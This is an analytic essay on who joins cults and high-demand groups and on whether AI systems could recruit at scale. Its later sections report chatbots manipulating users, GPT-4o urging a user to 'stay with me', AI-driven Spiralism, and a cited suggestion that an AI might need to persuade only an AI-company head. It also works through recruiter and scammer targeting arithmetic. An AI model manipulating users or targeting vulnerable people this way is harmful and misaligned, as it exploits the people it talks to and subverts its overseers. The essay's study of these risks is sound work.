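Barker's questionnaires for Unification Church members, workshop guests and outside control groups can help test these ideas. Comparing guests with outsiders shows who accepts an invitation, and comparing guests who joined with those who didn't shows whom the workshop persuaded.

Members clearly differed from the general population. Two-thirds of those in the West were men, mostly in their twenties and middle-class, according to a review of Barker's book in The Spectator (1984). Part of this profile probably reflects whom the recruiters approached, since young members looking for guests near a university will mostly meet students. Barker therefore chose controls from similar backgrounds.

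Compared with those controls, members did not seem especially damaged. *Who Joins Cults* (Godfrey, 2016) summarises a review by the sociologist Lorne Dawson, who found that Barker and the psychiatrist Saul Levine had reached similar conclusions. Joiners tended to come from stable, respectable families and to get on well with their parents. Many were over-achievers whose parents had raised them to care about the public good, and they were disappointed that the adult world did not seem to care about it. Barker thinks outsiders have also overlooked the appeal of the church's religious teaching.

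Barker also compared workshop guests by signs that someone might be suggestible, such as an unhappy childhood or a history of psychiatric trouble. The guests who seemed most vulnerable often did not join, or joined and soon left. They may have found the long days of fundraising too hard, or members may have encouraged them less because the church wanted energetic workers. Either way, the result counts against the idea that the workshops mainly recruited vulnerable people.

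Barker's evidence is limited because members described their childhoods after they had joined, and people devoted to a movement built around the ideal family may remember their own family kindly. But without a comparison with people who didn't join, almost any explanation seems to fit. Barker mentions one report that gave nine reasons why young adults join cults, including the search for a family, adolescent rebellion and dead-end jobs. Several of these reasons also apply to many young adults who never join a cult.

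### Clinical and personality studies

By the time of Barker's 1986 review, researchers had compared members' psychological test results with the general population's and found little sign of abnormality, though some clinical psychologists disputed this. In seven studies up to the early 1990s, the share of members or former members who had received counselling before joining ranged from 7% in Barker's research to 62% in a study of young American Jews.

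The seven figures for counselling average 38%, not far above the 33% reported by a comparison group of young Jews who had not joined a cult. But that group comes from the study with the 62% figure, in which joiners were nearly twice as likely as non-joiners to have had counselling. People who see a counsellor may be more troubled than average, or just more willing to ask for help.

Evidence about families is also mixed. *Family Environment as a Factor in Vulnerability*, a 1988 study, compared cult members' families with 35 families from community centres and churches around New York. Of ten scales, the two groups differed only on independence, where cult members' families scored higher. If the scales were unrelated, chance would produce at least one difference at the usual 5% threshold about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10), so this result is weak evidence that the families differed.

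More recent work on attachment, the emotional bond between a child and its parents, better supports the personality view. *Joining and leaving a new religious movement* (Buxant and Saroglou, 2007) reports interviews with 20 Belgians who had left a variety of groups, 16 of whom also completed questionnaires. It compares their answers with those of 113 current members and with norms for Belgian adults. On a seven-point measure of distance from their mothers in childhood, former members averaged 2.5, current members 1.6 and other Belgians 1.4. Former members also remembered having few friends before joining.

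But six of the 20 had entered their group as children because of their parents, so insecure childhoods can't explain why those six joined. On a measure of their present close relationships, the former members did not differ significantly from current members or from other Belgians. The study also supports the circumstances view, since seven of the 20 had suffered a blow such as divorce, bereavement or bankruptcy shortly before joining. Of the 14 who joined later in life, nine had been looking for company, answers or meaning in general, and only five were drawn by their group's particular teaching or practices.

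*Cult membership* (2017) reports high rates of psychiatric disorder among 31 former members who were interviewed. They also described relief on joining, which the study compares to the early stage of an addiction. Interviews with people who have already left can't easily establish which problems began before they joined. *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* (2026) concludes that the evidence does not support the idea that everyone who joins an abusive group already has a disorder. That is a cautious claim, because a disorder could still raise the risk of joining even if most people who join don't have one.

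### Distress before and after joining

People cite former members' distress both as evidence that troubled people join and as evidence that groups harm their members. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know how people felt at each stage. Buxant and Saroglou asked people to rate their well-being in the past and at the time of the study, with higher scores meaning better well-being.

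| | Past (before joining, for members) | Time of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Former members | 101 | 113 |
| Current members | 111 | 115 |
| Other Belgian adults | 119 | 114 |

By their own ratings, joiners had been less happy than other people and later caught up, but everyone rated the past from memory. The former members' improvement could also be due to chance, because only about a dozen people gave complete answers.

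German researchers avoided some of this problem by following 60 people for three years after they became involved with a Pentecostal parish, the New Apostolic Church or Jehovah's Witnesses. Among those who stayed, depression, anxiety and life satisfaction remained fairly steady and were similar to the general population's. Many recalled a crisis before joining, but the study hadn't begun by then, so the evidence for it still depends on memory. The results also can't show what happens in a group as controlling as Peoples Temple.

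Leaving is often distressing in itself. In *Unification Church ("Moonie") dropouts*, 36% of 66 former members reported serious emotional problems after they left, but the group seemed to have settled down after an average of 3.8 years. In *Being in-between* (Hadding, Semb and colleagues, 2023), eleven Swedish former members described a confusing, chaotic period between two ways of life. *Cult Experience* reports that many former members of the Church Universal and Triumphant, an American new religious movement, had been highly distressed and that this had eased since they left. Their personality scores were mostly normal, though they were less outgoing than average.

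This pattern fits a temporary crisis better than a lifelong disorder, but the groups can still be partly to blame for the distress. Most of the former members in Buxant and Saroglou's study lost friends or relatives when they left, and a group that tells members to shun those who leave has caused part of that distress. A clinician who meets someone in the first year after leaving may therefore see the effects of earlier troubles, membership and departure all at once.

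### Structural availability

Sociologists who favour the circumstances view often speak of structural availability, which means having few obligations or ties that would get in the way of joining. A graduate with no job yet and someone who has just moved to a strange city are both available in this sense. Dawson's review supports the idea, since converts to new religious movements tend to have fewer and weaker social ties. Galanter found the same when he compared workshop guests who joined with those who dropped out late. But Dawson adds that complete loners are unlikely to join.

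In *Constructing cultist mind control*, Robbins disputes the assumption, sometimes made by opponents of cults, that pursuing available people is coercive in itself. A university rowing club also looks for newcomers with free evenings and few friends, but people don't call its recruitment mind control.

Political activism offers a good test of structural availability, because organisers sometimes have records of people who agreed to take part and then dropped out. In 1964 civil rights groups recruited students, mostly white northerners, for a dangerous summer of registering Black voters in Mississippi. About a quarter of the applicants they accepted withdrew. The sociologist Doug McAdam found that those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work and had stronger ties to other volunteers than those who withdrew. Availability helps explain who could apply but not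 who went, because nearly all the applicants were young and free for the summer.

König argues that dense networks help most activist movements recruit, but that the New Age is an exception. That exception is doubtful, because Everton cites a study in which people with New Age friends and relatives were the most likely to take part.

Jihadist networks show a similar pattern. Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, studied members of the global Salafi jihad, the movement that includes al-Qaeda. Everton reports that 83% of them had joined through a social tie. Sageman concluded that anger at American policy may have enlarged the pool of recruits, but that generally only people with a tie to the movement joined. In 2007 he told the US Senate that neither poverty nor mental illness produced radicals, and that friendship and kinship drew them in.

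His sample only partly fits structural availability. About 70% had joined while living outside the country where they grew up, as students, workers or refugees. But nearly three-quarters were married, which is hard to reconcile with having few obligations, although some may have married after joining. Peoples Temple fits even less well, because whole families joined it together.

A friend in a group probably provides both the invitation and a reason to accept it. Weak ties outside the group probably make it easier to say yes, since there is no worried wife or demanding job to hold the person back. Someone with no friends has nobody to invite him, which may be why loners seldom join groups that recruit through friends.

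### How samples shape the answer

Much of the early picture of the typical recruit came from Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman's survey, in which 44% of the former members came from the Unification Church. Langone (2005) reports that its respondents joined at age 21 and stayed for 2.7 years on average, while those in his own broader survey joined at 24.8 and stayed for 6.7 years. The church was recruiting on college campuses at the time, so a survey with so many of its former members was bound to suggest that cults attract students.

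The idea that converts are young people in a developmental crisis dates from the same decade (Lewis, 2014, *The Youth-Crisis Model of Conversion*). *Whatever Happened to Youthful Converts?* presents Lewis's data on seven new religions, in six of which the age of new converts gradually rose.

Lewis estimated earlier converts' ages from current data, which may exaggerate the rise in age at joining. Someone who joined at 60 in 1975 has probably died and can't fill in a questionnaire as a 20-year-old recruit from that year still can, so early converts would look younger than they were. Departures could have the opposite effect if young converts leave sooner. Still, adolescent crises can't explain the growth of a group that recruits mainly 40-year-olds.

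Many former cult members grew up in the group rather than joining it. Williams and Raghavan, in *Do Prior Religious Beliefs Play A Role in Cult Susceptibility*, interviewed 115 people whom they found partly through recovery groups, and 45% had been born or raised in a cult. Of the other 63, 84% had a religious upbringing. This does not necessarily contradict Dawson's view that people with weak religious backgrounds are more likely to join, because many people drift away from a religious upbringing. The study also had no comparison group to show how common such an upbringing was among people who didn't join.

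Two-thirds of Williams and Raghavan's respondents were women, whereas two-thirds of Barker's Western members were men. The groups may have recruited differently, or women may be more willing to join a support group afterwards. Langone warns in *Research on Destructive Cults* that applying one study's results to cult members in general is "suggestive at best", because nobody agrees on what counts as a cult.

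### How well anyone can predict who will join

Suppose 1% of adults join a high-demand group at some point, and a risk factor such as a recent bereavement triples this chance. That would be a strong effect, but 97% of people with the risk factor would still not join.

Suppose one adult in ten has the risk factor. In a town of 10,000 adults, 30 of the 1,000 people with it will join, along with 90 of the 9,000 without it. Warning everyone with the risk factor would alarm 970 people who would not have joined and miss three-quarters of those who will.

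Combining risk factors doesn't help much in predicting who will join. If three unrelated factors each tripled the chance of joining and their effects multiplied, a person with all three would have a 27% chance. But if each factor affected one adult in ten, only ten people in the town would have all three, and they would account for about three of the town's roughly 173 joiners.

Even a very strong predictor that most recruits share can be almost useless for picking out the next recruit. In a hypothetical group of a million young men, 10,000 have a social tie to the jihadist movement and 100 join it, 83 of whom had a tie. Men with a tie are then nearly 500 times as likely to join as men without one, yet more than 99% of them do not join. The 83% is Sageman's figure, and the other numbers are invented.

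Before first contact, nobody can reliably predict which individuals will join, and personality tests and life events both fall far short. Prediction gets easier once someone has begun to take part. About 30% of the people who stayed past the first weekend of Galanter's workshops eventually joined, and knowing which guests had close friends or family at home would have helped a lot in predicting who they would be. The evidence favours circumstances and relationships over a distinct personality type, though it does not rule out that some people are more vulnerable than others.

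A recruiter doesn't need to predict which individuals will join. If 3% of recently bereaved people say yes and 1% of everyone else does, approaching only the bereaved takes about 33 attempts per recruit instead of 100.

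## Whether low conversion rates show a limit or a choice

A low conversion rate may reflect recruiters' choices about whom to approach rather than a limit on how many people they could persuade. A recruiter who approaches only bereaved people, for example, misses others who would have said yes.

### The case for a limit

The best evidence for a limit comes from people who received a lot of attention and still said no. About nine in ten guests at the Unification Church's workshops did not join, and most of those who did soon left. The economist Laurence Iannaccone starts from an earlier stage in *The Market for Martyrs* (2006), reporting that fewer than one in 200 people who visited one of the church's centres were still in the movement two years later. He points out that the church was one of the most successful new religions of its time.

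The 0.5% figure for visitors is weaker evidence than it looks. Just under 4% of workshop guests were still members after two years. If both figures are right, and members joined through a workshop, only about one visitor in eight attended one (0.5 ÷ 4). The rest never received the intensive attention, so the fact that they didn't join isn't evidence of how well it worked.

Appeals to strangers did even worse. Young Oon Kim, the missionary whom Lofland and Stark called Miss Lee, spent her first year in the United States giving lectures and sending out press releases. Her group later tried radio spots and public meetings in San Francisco. According to Iannaccone, none of this produced any converts. Friendship also failed to convert people firmly attached to another religion. Several members became friendly with Mormon missionaries who called on the group, but Kim and her followers could not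 convert the missionaries.

Conversion rates have stayed low despite long practice. Jehovah's Witnesses preached for nearly twice as many hours in 2019 as in 1994, but baptised almost the same number of people. If enough effort and experience could win over most people, a movement that has preached since the nineteenth century should have learned how by now.

### Why strict churches repel people

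A group may benefit when some people refuse to join. In a model that Iannaccone first published in 1992, churches suffer from free riders, people who enjoy the benefits of membership without contributing. A service is better when the pews are full and everyone sings. Someone who comes only for weddings, funerals and childcare gets much of the benefit and adds little. A church can't easily measure commitment, but it can demand a visible sacrifice, such as wearing distinctive dress or giving up alcohol.

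Suppose a church has 50 committed members who each give it ten hours a week and 50 half-hearted ones who each give two. If each person's benefit equals the average number of hours members give, everyone gets a benefit of six. The church then bans alcohol and weekend outings. The ban reduces the benefit by two for each committed member but would reduce it by 11 for each half-hearted member, so the half-hearted members leave. The average rises to ten, and each committed member now gets eight after subtracting the two lost to the ban.

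The church has lost half its members, and its conversion rate will probably fall too, because half-hearted newcomers no longer join. But everyone who remains is better off, and recruiters have good reason not to talk reluctant people into joining.

Rodney Stark illustrates the effect with American surveys from 1972 to 1994, which included 430 Latter-day Saints. Of those who attended church at least weekly, 91% identified strongly with their religion, compared with 25% of the rest. If both groups attended, the figure for the congregation would be 62%. This doesn't show that strict rules produced the difference, because people who go to church every week are likely to be more committed whatever the rules. The rules also hadn't driven out all the less active members, 59% of whom drank alcohol but still called themselves Latter-day Saints.

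*A Theory of Liberal Churches* (Makowsky, 2010) finds that the model explains the success of very strict groups well, but is less satisfactory for groups that ask for a moderate sacrifice. That is awkward for Stark, who uses the model to explain a church he considers strict, but not too strict.

Iannaccone expects groups to recruit more selectively as they demand more sacrifice. Secret violent groups have the strongest reason to be selective, because one unreliable member can send all the others to prison. He argues that these groups prefer stable, educated recruits to desperate volunteers.

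The model explains why a group might choose to turn people away, but it also assumes a limit on recruiters' influence. If recruiters could make half-hearted people committed, the church would not need to repel them.

Stark also reports more direct restraint by the mission presidents who supervised Latter-day Saint missionaries. In the mid-1990s, presidents in many countries, including most of Latin America, were trying to limit conversions because they feared that untaught newcomers would overwhelm local congregations. Membership in Latin America had grown sixfold between 1978 and 1993, and Brazilian men often became bishops within a year of baptism. Stark doesn't say how many conversions the presidents prevented, and Stewart's account of monthly baptism targets suggests that many missions were doing the opposite. In any case, the policy applied to people who were ready to join, so it can't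 explain why nearly everyone refuses at the door.

### Why scammers send implausible emails

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, offers a different reason for putting people off. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), he asks why fraudsters who lie about everything else name a country that many people associate with fraud. On a website that catalogues scam emails, 51% of the emails mentioned Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% mentioned a different West African country.

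His answer is that emails cost almost nothing to send, but every reply starts a long correspondence. An absurd story puts off people who would have become suspicious halfway through, so the scammer can spend his time on the few likely to pay.

Suppose N people reply and a fraction d of them would eventually pay. The scammer makes a net profit of G from each payer and loses C, the cost of the correspondence, on everyone else. If he follows up all the replies, his expected return is

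N × [d × G − (1 − d) × C].

This is positive only if d is greater than C ÷ (G + C). If 1% of those who reply would pay, G must be more than 99 times C.

The table compares two invented emails, each sent to a million people. Every victim pays $2,000.

| | Absurd email | Plausible email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 5,000 |
| Victims | 10 | 20 |
| Victims as a share of replies | 10% | 0.4% |
| Profit if each reply costs $20 to follow up | $18,000 | −$60,000 |
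| Profit if each reply costs $1 to follow up | $19,900 | $35,000 |

At $20 a reply, the scammer breaks even when 1% of those who reply pay. Only 0.4% of those who reply to the plausible email pay, so it loses money. At $1 a reply, he needs only 0.05%. Once the cost falls below about $4, the plausible email is more profitable than the absurd one. A scammer who switches to it doubles his number of victims, while his conversion rate among people who reply drops from 10% to 0.4%. He is as persuasive as before, and the rate drops because he can now profit from pursuing less likely targets.

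Herley also calculates how many persuadable people a scammer should leave alone to maximize profit. In one example, a success earns nine times what a failure costs, and when shown one person who would pay and one who wouldn't, the scammer can tell which is which 90% of the time. If 10% of the population would pay, the scammer should pursue 82% of those who would. If only 1% would pay, the scammer should pursue 34% of them. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore cuts the number of actual victims by a factor of 24.

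Scammers with little money have to be even more cautious. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a scammer who makes 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of failing every time. He may run out of money before his first success, even if the scheme would be profitable in the long run.

Herley derived all this from theory, without interviewing scammers or testing different emails, and many senders may have just copied one another's letters. Romance-baiting scams open with plausible messages, as his model would predict when labour is cheap and a single victim can lose more than $100,000. Their workers drop poor prospects during the first few conversations rather than through the opening message. But since the model can fit both absurd and plausible openings, testing it properly would require figures for what each kind of scammer spends and earns.

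Religious recruiters choose their targets too. Iannaccone reports that Unification Church members soon learned not to waste time at church socials or denominational student centres, where most people already had a religion. They avoided these places only because the people there were so hard to convert, so recruiters' selectivity can be a response to limits on whom they can persuade.

### Large requests and unequal recruiters

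Conversion rates may also be low because the groups ask so much of recruits. Langone made this point about the workshops, whose recruits became full-time missionaries. MLM companies, which ask for far less, signed up roughly one in six of the adults their sellers had ever approached. About five times as many people belonged to Peoples Temple as moved to Guyana with it.

Conversion rates may also be low because most recruiters are not very good. Chris Edwards was helping to win over newcomers in his fourth week at Boonville. Latter-day Saint missionaries are mostly young volunteers who go home just as they become experienced. Those in southern Brazil differed widely in their results. A movement whose average recruiter was as good as its best might convert many more people.

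### Testing the explanations

If recruiters worked harder, became more skilled or asked for less, each explanation would predict a somewhat different result.

| Explanation | More effort per person | More skill | A smaller request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion ceiling | Little gain after a certain point | Little gain | More people agree, up to a new ceiling |
| Selectivity | New recruits among people once dropped | Less time wasted on poor prospects | More people are worth pursuing |
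| Large request | Some gain, if it allows smaller steps | Some gain | Large gain |
| Unskilled recruiters | Little gain without training | Large gain | Some gain |

The evidence on whether more effort wins more converts is mixed. The Witnesses' extra hours brought no more baptisms, and when the number of Latter-day Saint missionaries jumped after 2012, baptisms did not rise for long. Both results are consistent with a limit on how many people will join. But these are totals, and much of the extra time may have gone to people who had already refused or who closed the door immediately. In southern Brazil, teaching more lessons went with more baptisms, but contacting more strangers did not. That suggests some students would have joined with more attention, unless missionaries were already giving more lessons to the keenest students.

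Skill matters in some settings. Chinese interrogators tripled their success rate with experience, though they were extracting false confessions rather than winning converts. The differences between missionaries are harder to interpret, because a successful missionary may be more persuasive than her colleagues or better at choosing whom to teach.

Who receives a request can matter more than how large it is. Although smaller requests usually get more agreement, Aum Shinrikyo persuaded some of its yoga students to give up their careers but hardly any of the general public to vote for it.

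A fixed limit also can't explain sudden changes in conversion rates. After the failed prophecy of 1975, baptisms among American Jehovah's Witnesses fell far more steeply than preaching hours, and Latter-day Saint conversions jumped in 2025 with no obvious change in tactics. If there is a limit, it depends on the message and on what is happening in people's lives.

Members seem to have persuaded some workshop guests who still refused to join. The late dropouts in Galanter's study believed the teaching as much as the people who joined, but apparently didn't think it was worth giving up their ties outside the group. This supports the view that the group asked too much of many guests, and is weaker evidence of a limit on changing people's beliefs.

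Conversion rates alone can't show whether recruiters gain few members because few people can be persuaded or because the recruiters pursue few people. Suppose they drop 900 of 1,000 people after one conversation, spend weeks with the other 100 and gain ten members. Their records will look the same whether none of the 900 would have joined after weeks of attention or 90 would have. Surveys of members can't settle the question because they leave out everyone the recruiters dropped. Total recruiting hours can't either, unless they are broken down by person. A good test would have recruiters pursue a random half of the people they would normally drop, but running one for a group that harms its members would be unethical.

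### Whether the best cult leaders mark the limit

People who worry about AI risk have a version of the same argument. The blogger nostalgebraist doubted that anyone could create cults better than history's best cult leaders. An AI might become another L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but nostalgebraist was sceptical that it could become a "super-Hubbard" who attracted people with no inclination to join a cult.

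The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that the most extreme case seen so far is not evidence of a maximum. He gave the example of Socrates, who might have thought that temperatures could not fall much below 40°F because Athens rarely got colder. Scientists located absolute zero through experiments and theory, and Alexander had seen no comparable evidence for a limit on manipulation. He also denied that Hubbard had reached the human limit, and gave two counterexamples. Hitler joined a party of 55 people and later ruled Germany. Muhammad, whom Alexander was careful not to call manipulative, began by converting his own family and had conquered Arabia by the time he died.

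Alexander is right that the best performance so far need not be the best possible, but this leaves open how much better than the best human anyone could be. His historical examples are less convincing. Hitler rose in a country in crisis, and an equally gifted speaker in a stable one might have remained obscure. Hardly any leader has built mass movements from nothing in two different societies. The size of a following therefore depends heavily on circumstances, so it is a poor measure of skill, whether one is arguing for or against a limit.

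In *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’*, the essayist Gwern Branwen writes that classic brainwashing strategies "don't actually work", so controlling even an uploaded human brain would take more than applying them. This is a good reason to doubt those particular techniques, but other methods might work better.

Another essay, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, argues that an AI would not have to be much more persuasive than people are. It points to users whom chatbots have already manipulated, and describes appeals to romantic love, religious awe and a feeling of intellectual superiority. It grants that these users are probably more mentally ill than average, but expects smarter models to affect more people. It also suggests that an AI might need to win over only one person, such as the head of an AI company. That could be much harder than founding a cult, because nearly all successful recruiters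 can move on when someone refuses, while an AI that needs one particular person can't.

Experiments published in June 2026 tested whether expert humans reach the limit of how much a single written conversation can change someone's views. Jack Clark (2026) summarises the four studies, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, in *Import AI 462*. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position on a 100-point scale and then exchanged messages with either a person or an AI. The AI systems changed people's views more than ordinary people or elite debaters did. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap between the debaters and the AI but did not close it.

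The AI systems also beat professional canvassers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, most of whom had held thousands of conversations, moved opinions by 6.9 points. The AI moved them by 5.9 points more. In another test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and according to Clark, the AI was nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising money.

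These results show that the best human persuaders are not already at the limit, at least in written conversation. The AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and keep its messages to human length. The faster AI had apparently won by supplying more information, and it is not clear how much that would help a recruiter, since friendship usually came before belief for Lofland and Stark's converts. The experiments also tested whether people would change their minds about a policy or give away part of a £1 bonus, which are much smaller steps than leaving a family or a career.

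## What an AI recruiter could and could not change

A recruiter who works through friendship can look after only a few people at a time. An AI system that could hold a million long conversations at once would remove that limit, even if it were no better at making friends than an average missionary. It is harder to predict how many members a group would gain, because talking is only part of a recruiter's work.

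### Five limits on human recruiters

The most obvious limit on recruitment is the number of hours people must spend on each recruit. Latter-day Saint missionaries spend hundreds of hours per convert, and Jehovah's Witnesses spend thousands per baptism. An AI could do almost all the talking that can happen by text or phone, but it could not cook dinner for a guest or sit beside a nervous newcomer at a service.

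Good recruiters are also scarce. A movement can't copy its best missionary, but an AI operator can use the same model and instructions in every conversation. In the June 2026 debate experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, none of the 275 human persuaders assessed individually, including four world debating champions, had an estimated persuasiveness above the AI's average. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, tested 19 LLMs on 76,977 people. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive and better instructions up to 27%, while tailoring messages to the listener and using larger models mattered less. The methods that increased persuasion also made the models' factual claims less accurate. Both papers concern political opinions, and making friends may require different skills.

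As a movement grows, its leader has less time for each follower. *Need spiritual guidance?* (Bharath, 2026) describes a family in Chennai, India, who turned to ChatGPT after a 27-year-old relative died in a car crash. They later found a compassionate guru, but he had limited time for them. A chatbot built on a leader's talks could answer every follower at any hour. It would not help with the decisions that only the leader can make, and Asahara's bad decisions harmed Aum Shinrikyo more than any shortage of his time did.

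Human recruiters also lose faith and leave, as most of the Unification Church's recruits did within two years. Software doesn't lose faith, but if the company behind it replaces the model, every copy can change on the same day, and a group that relied on the old model may need new recruiters. Research assistants who graded conversations for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) noted that OpenAI's GPT-4o claimed to be conscious and told a user to "stay with me". Its successor, GPT-5, more often calmed the user down, though it sometimes kept entertaining strange ideas.

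The last limit is language. Scam compounds already use AI to translate their messages, so for written conversation this limit has largely gone.

### A model of recruitment

A simple equation shows how much the number of conversations matters:

change in membership in a year = R × p − q × M

If recruiters keep up R relationships at once, and each person in one has a yearly chance p of joining, the group gains about R × p members a year. If it has M members and a share q of them leave each year, it loses M × q. Growth stops when the two are equal, at M = R × p ÷ q.

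Suppose a group has 100 full-time recruiters who each spend 15 minutes a day on each of 20 people, for a total of 2,000 relationships. If 5% of these people join each year, the group gains 100 members a year. The 5% is a guess, between the one in 37 baptised among people who agreed to a second visit in southern Brazil and the one in ten who joined after a workshop. Suppose also that 37% of members leave each year, which matches the Unification Church, where about 40% of joiners remained after two years (0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.40). With 200 members, the group loses 74 a year and so grows by 26. It stops growing at about 270.

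A million such relationships would take 50,000 human recruiters. The table shows what happens if an AI keeps them up instead.

| Recruiter | Relationships | Chance of joining in a year | Members leaving in a year | Joiners a year | Membership when growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 2,000 | 5% | 37% | 100 | 270 |
| AI, as effective as people | 1,000,000 | 5% | 37% | 50,000 | 135,000 |
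| AI, 50 times less effective | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 37% | 1,000 | 2,700 |
| AI, 50 times less effective, with less loyal members | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 90% | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| AI, 500 times less effective | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 37% | 100 | 270 |

The AI could be 500 times less likely than a person to recruit someone through each relationship and still match the human team. Raising the share of members who leave from 37% to 90% cuts the final membership by a little more than half, while lowering the chance of joining from 5% to 0.01% cuts it 500-fold. Final membership therefore depends mostly on the chance of joining. Nobody has measured that chance for an AI, although experiments have measured how attached people become to one and how far it changes their opinions.

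### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking AI

The largest test of attachment is Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). The researchers made five versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, by adding different amounts of a "steering vector" to its internal activity. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, talked about its supposed feelings and showed great interest in the user. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and to either personal or political topics. Participants talked to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

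In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was four points. Participants' sadness when conversations ended, a sign of attachment, rose over the month and was about six points higher with the warm versions. A month with the warm versions also left people more eager to seek AI companionship in future, while a single conversation did not.

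Attachment peaked with a moderately warm version of the model, so an operator couldn't keep increasing it by adding compliments. By the researchers' measure, the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to the most effective level of warmth.

Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because these participants wanted the AI more and liked it less over the month. They estimated that the warm versions produced one extra case for every 23 users, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also personal. These figures call for some caution because much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI, and because the comparison was with a deliberately cold AI rather than with no AI.

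In the recruitment model, this trial provides more evidence about R than about p. It suggests that an AI could maintain a great many relationships and that some people would miss it. But the AI never asked anyone to give money, move house or come to a meeting.

The trial also found no detectable effect of warmth on loneliness or social connection. Similarly, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to either a companion chatbot, Replika, or word games for 21 days, and found that the chatbot did not significantly change people's relationships overall. Participants who most wanted company tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with family and friends. High-demand groups loosen members' outside ties. A few weeks with an ordinary chatbot evidently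 does not do this to the average user, though an AI instructed to do it might.

### Writing at human speed

The AI in the debate experiments lost its lead over the coached debaters when it had to write at human speed and length. Its normal replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limits cut the checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. An AI posing as a human friend would have to write like one and so lose this advantage, but it would still be as persuasive as a coached debater in each of its million conversations.

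The effects also faded. The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI had also raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence in the pound, but when the researchers offered people a new bonus four and a half months later, the AI's earlier persuasion had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

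Recruiters keep persuasion from fading by seeing the person again the next day. The experiments can't show whether the effects of repeated conversations with an AI would accumulate, because participants usually discussed each issue only once. Participants were also talking to strangers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* points out that the AI's lead may not hold against people the listener already trusts. A recruit's sister who wants him home is one such person.

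### Followings around chatbots

People have already built followings with the help of chatbots. Bharath reports that the Indian guru Jaggi Vasudev, known as Sadhguru, has an app that answers questions from a database of his teachings. The self-help author Deepak Chopra offers "Digital Deepak", and Vikas Sahu founded GitaGPT, which draws on the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture. *They look like religious teachers. But they’re AI — and millions are listening* (Anis, 2026) describes AI-generated teachers with very large audiences. Stark and Bainbridge would probably call most of these followers an audience or clients, since they watch or ask questions and give little in return.

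Spiralism, a loose set of mystical beliefs about AI consciousness, arose in conversations with chatbots and seems to have had no founder. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, by Adele Lopez, the researcher who named Spiralism, draws on a search of hundreds of Reddit accounts. It reports almost no cases before January 2025 and a surge that April, mostly among users of GPT-4o. Typically, a user announced that a chatbot had "awakened", began posting its manifestos, and started a project with it a month or two later. Some users spread prompts meant to bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots. Others set up forums, campaigned for AI rights, or saved a character's description so that another company's model could play it. Users' commitments escalated much as recruits' did at Boonville, but no human recruiter asked for them.

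TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) gives Lopez's estimate of about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025. That is close to Aum's membership in Japan, but Aum had buildings, businesses and 1,400 full-time renunciants. About 30% of the Spiralist characters tracked by another group, CivAI, organised some kind of project. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that many of the accounts drew little or no response. The cult researcher Matthew Remski compared the movement to "a shared spiritual hobby" in an article reposted by CultNEWS101 (2025).

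The estimate of 10,000 is uncertain because it is based on similar language in public posts, not on any act of joining. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. If the number were 200 million, the Spiralists would be one user in 20,000. This is not a conversion rate for an AI recruiter, because most users never had a long conversation about consciousness and no one set out to recruit them. But a tiny share of a huge number of conversations can produce thousands of followers.

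Lopez thinks most of these relationships are parasitic, mainly because the chatbot reinforces the user's false beliefs. A kinder explanation, from a reader's comment listed as *into the spiralverse*, is that users believe they are helping fellow sentient beings in trouble. If so, they have a cause, and might work for it even when the chatbot offers them little. Many of the young people who sold flowers for Moon also worked for a cause and got little in return.

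Some followings began in conversation and later gained organisers. Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* (2025) describes a belief in mythological beings inside LLMs, which grew out of an investigation into ChatGPT's quirks and soon had human devotees and a traded cryptocurrency token. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that while Spiralist communities were forming online, some spiritual influencers tried to profit from the growing interest in digital spirituality. According to Hyde's *Prophet bots* (2026), AI agents seem to have invented Crustafarianism on Moltbook, a social network where humans may only watch. Moltbook had 1.5 million registered accounts within four days, but these were meant for software, so the figure doesn't measure human converts.

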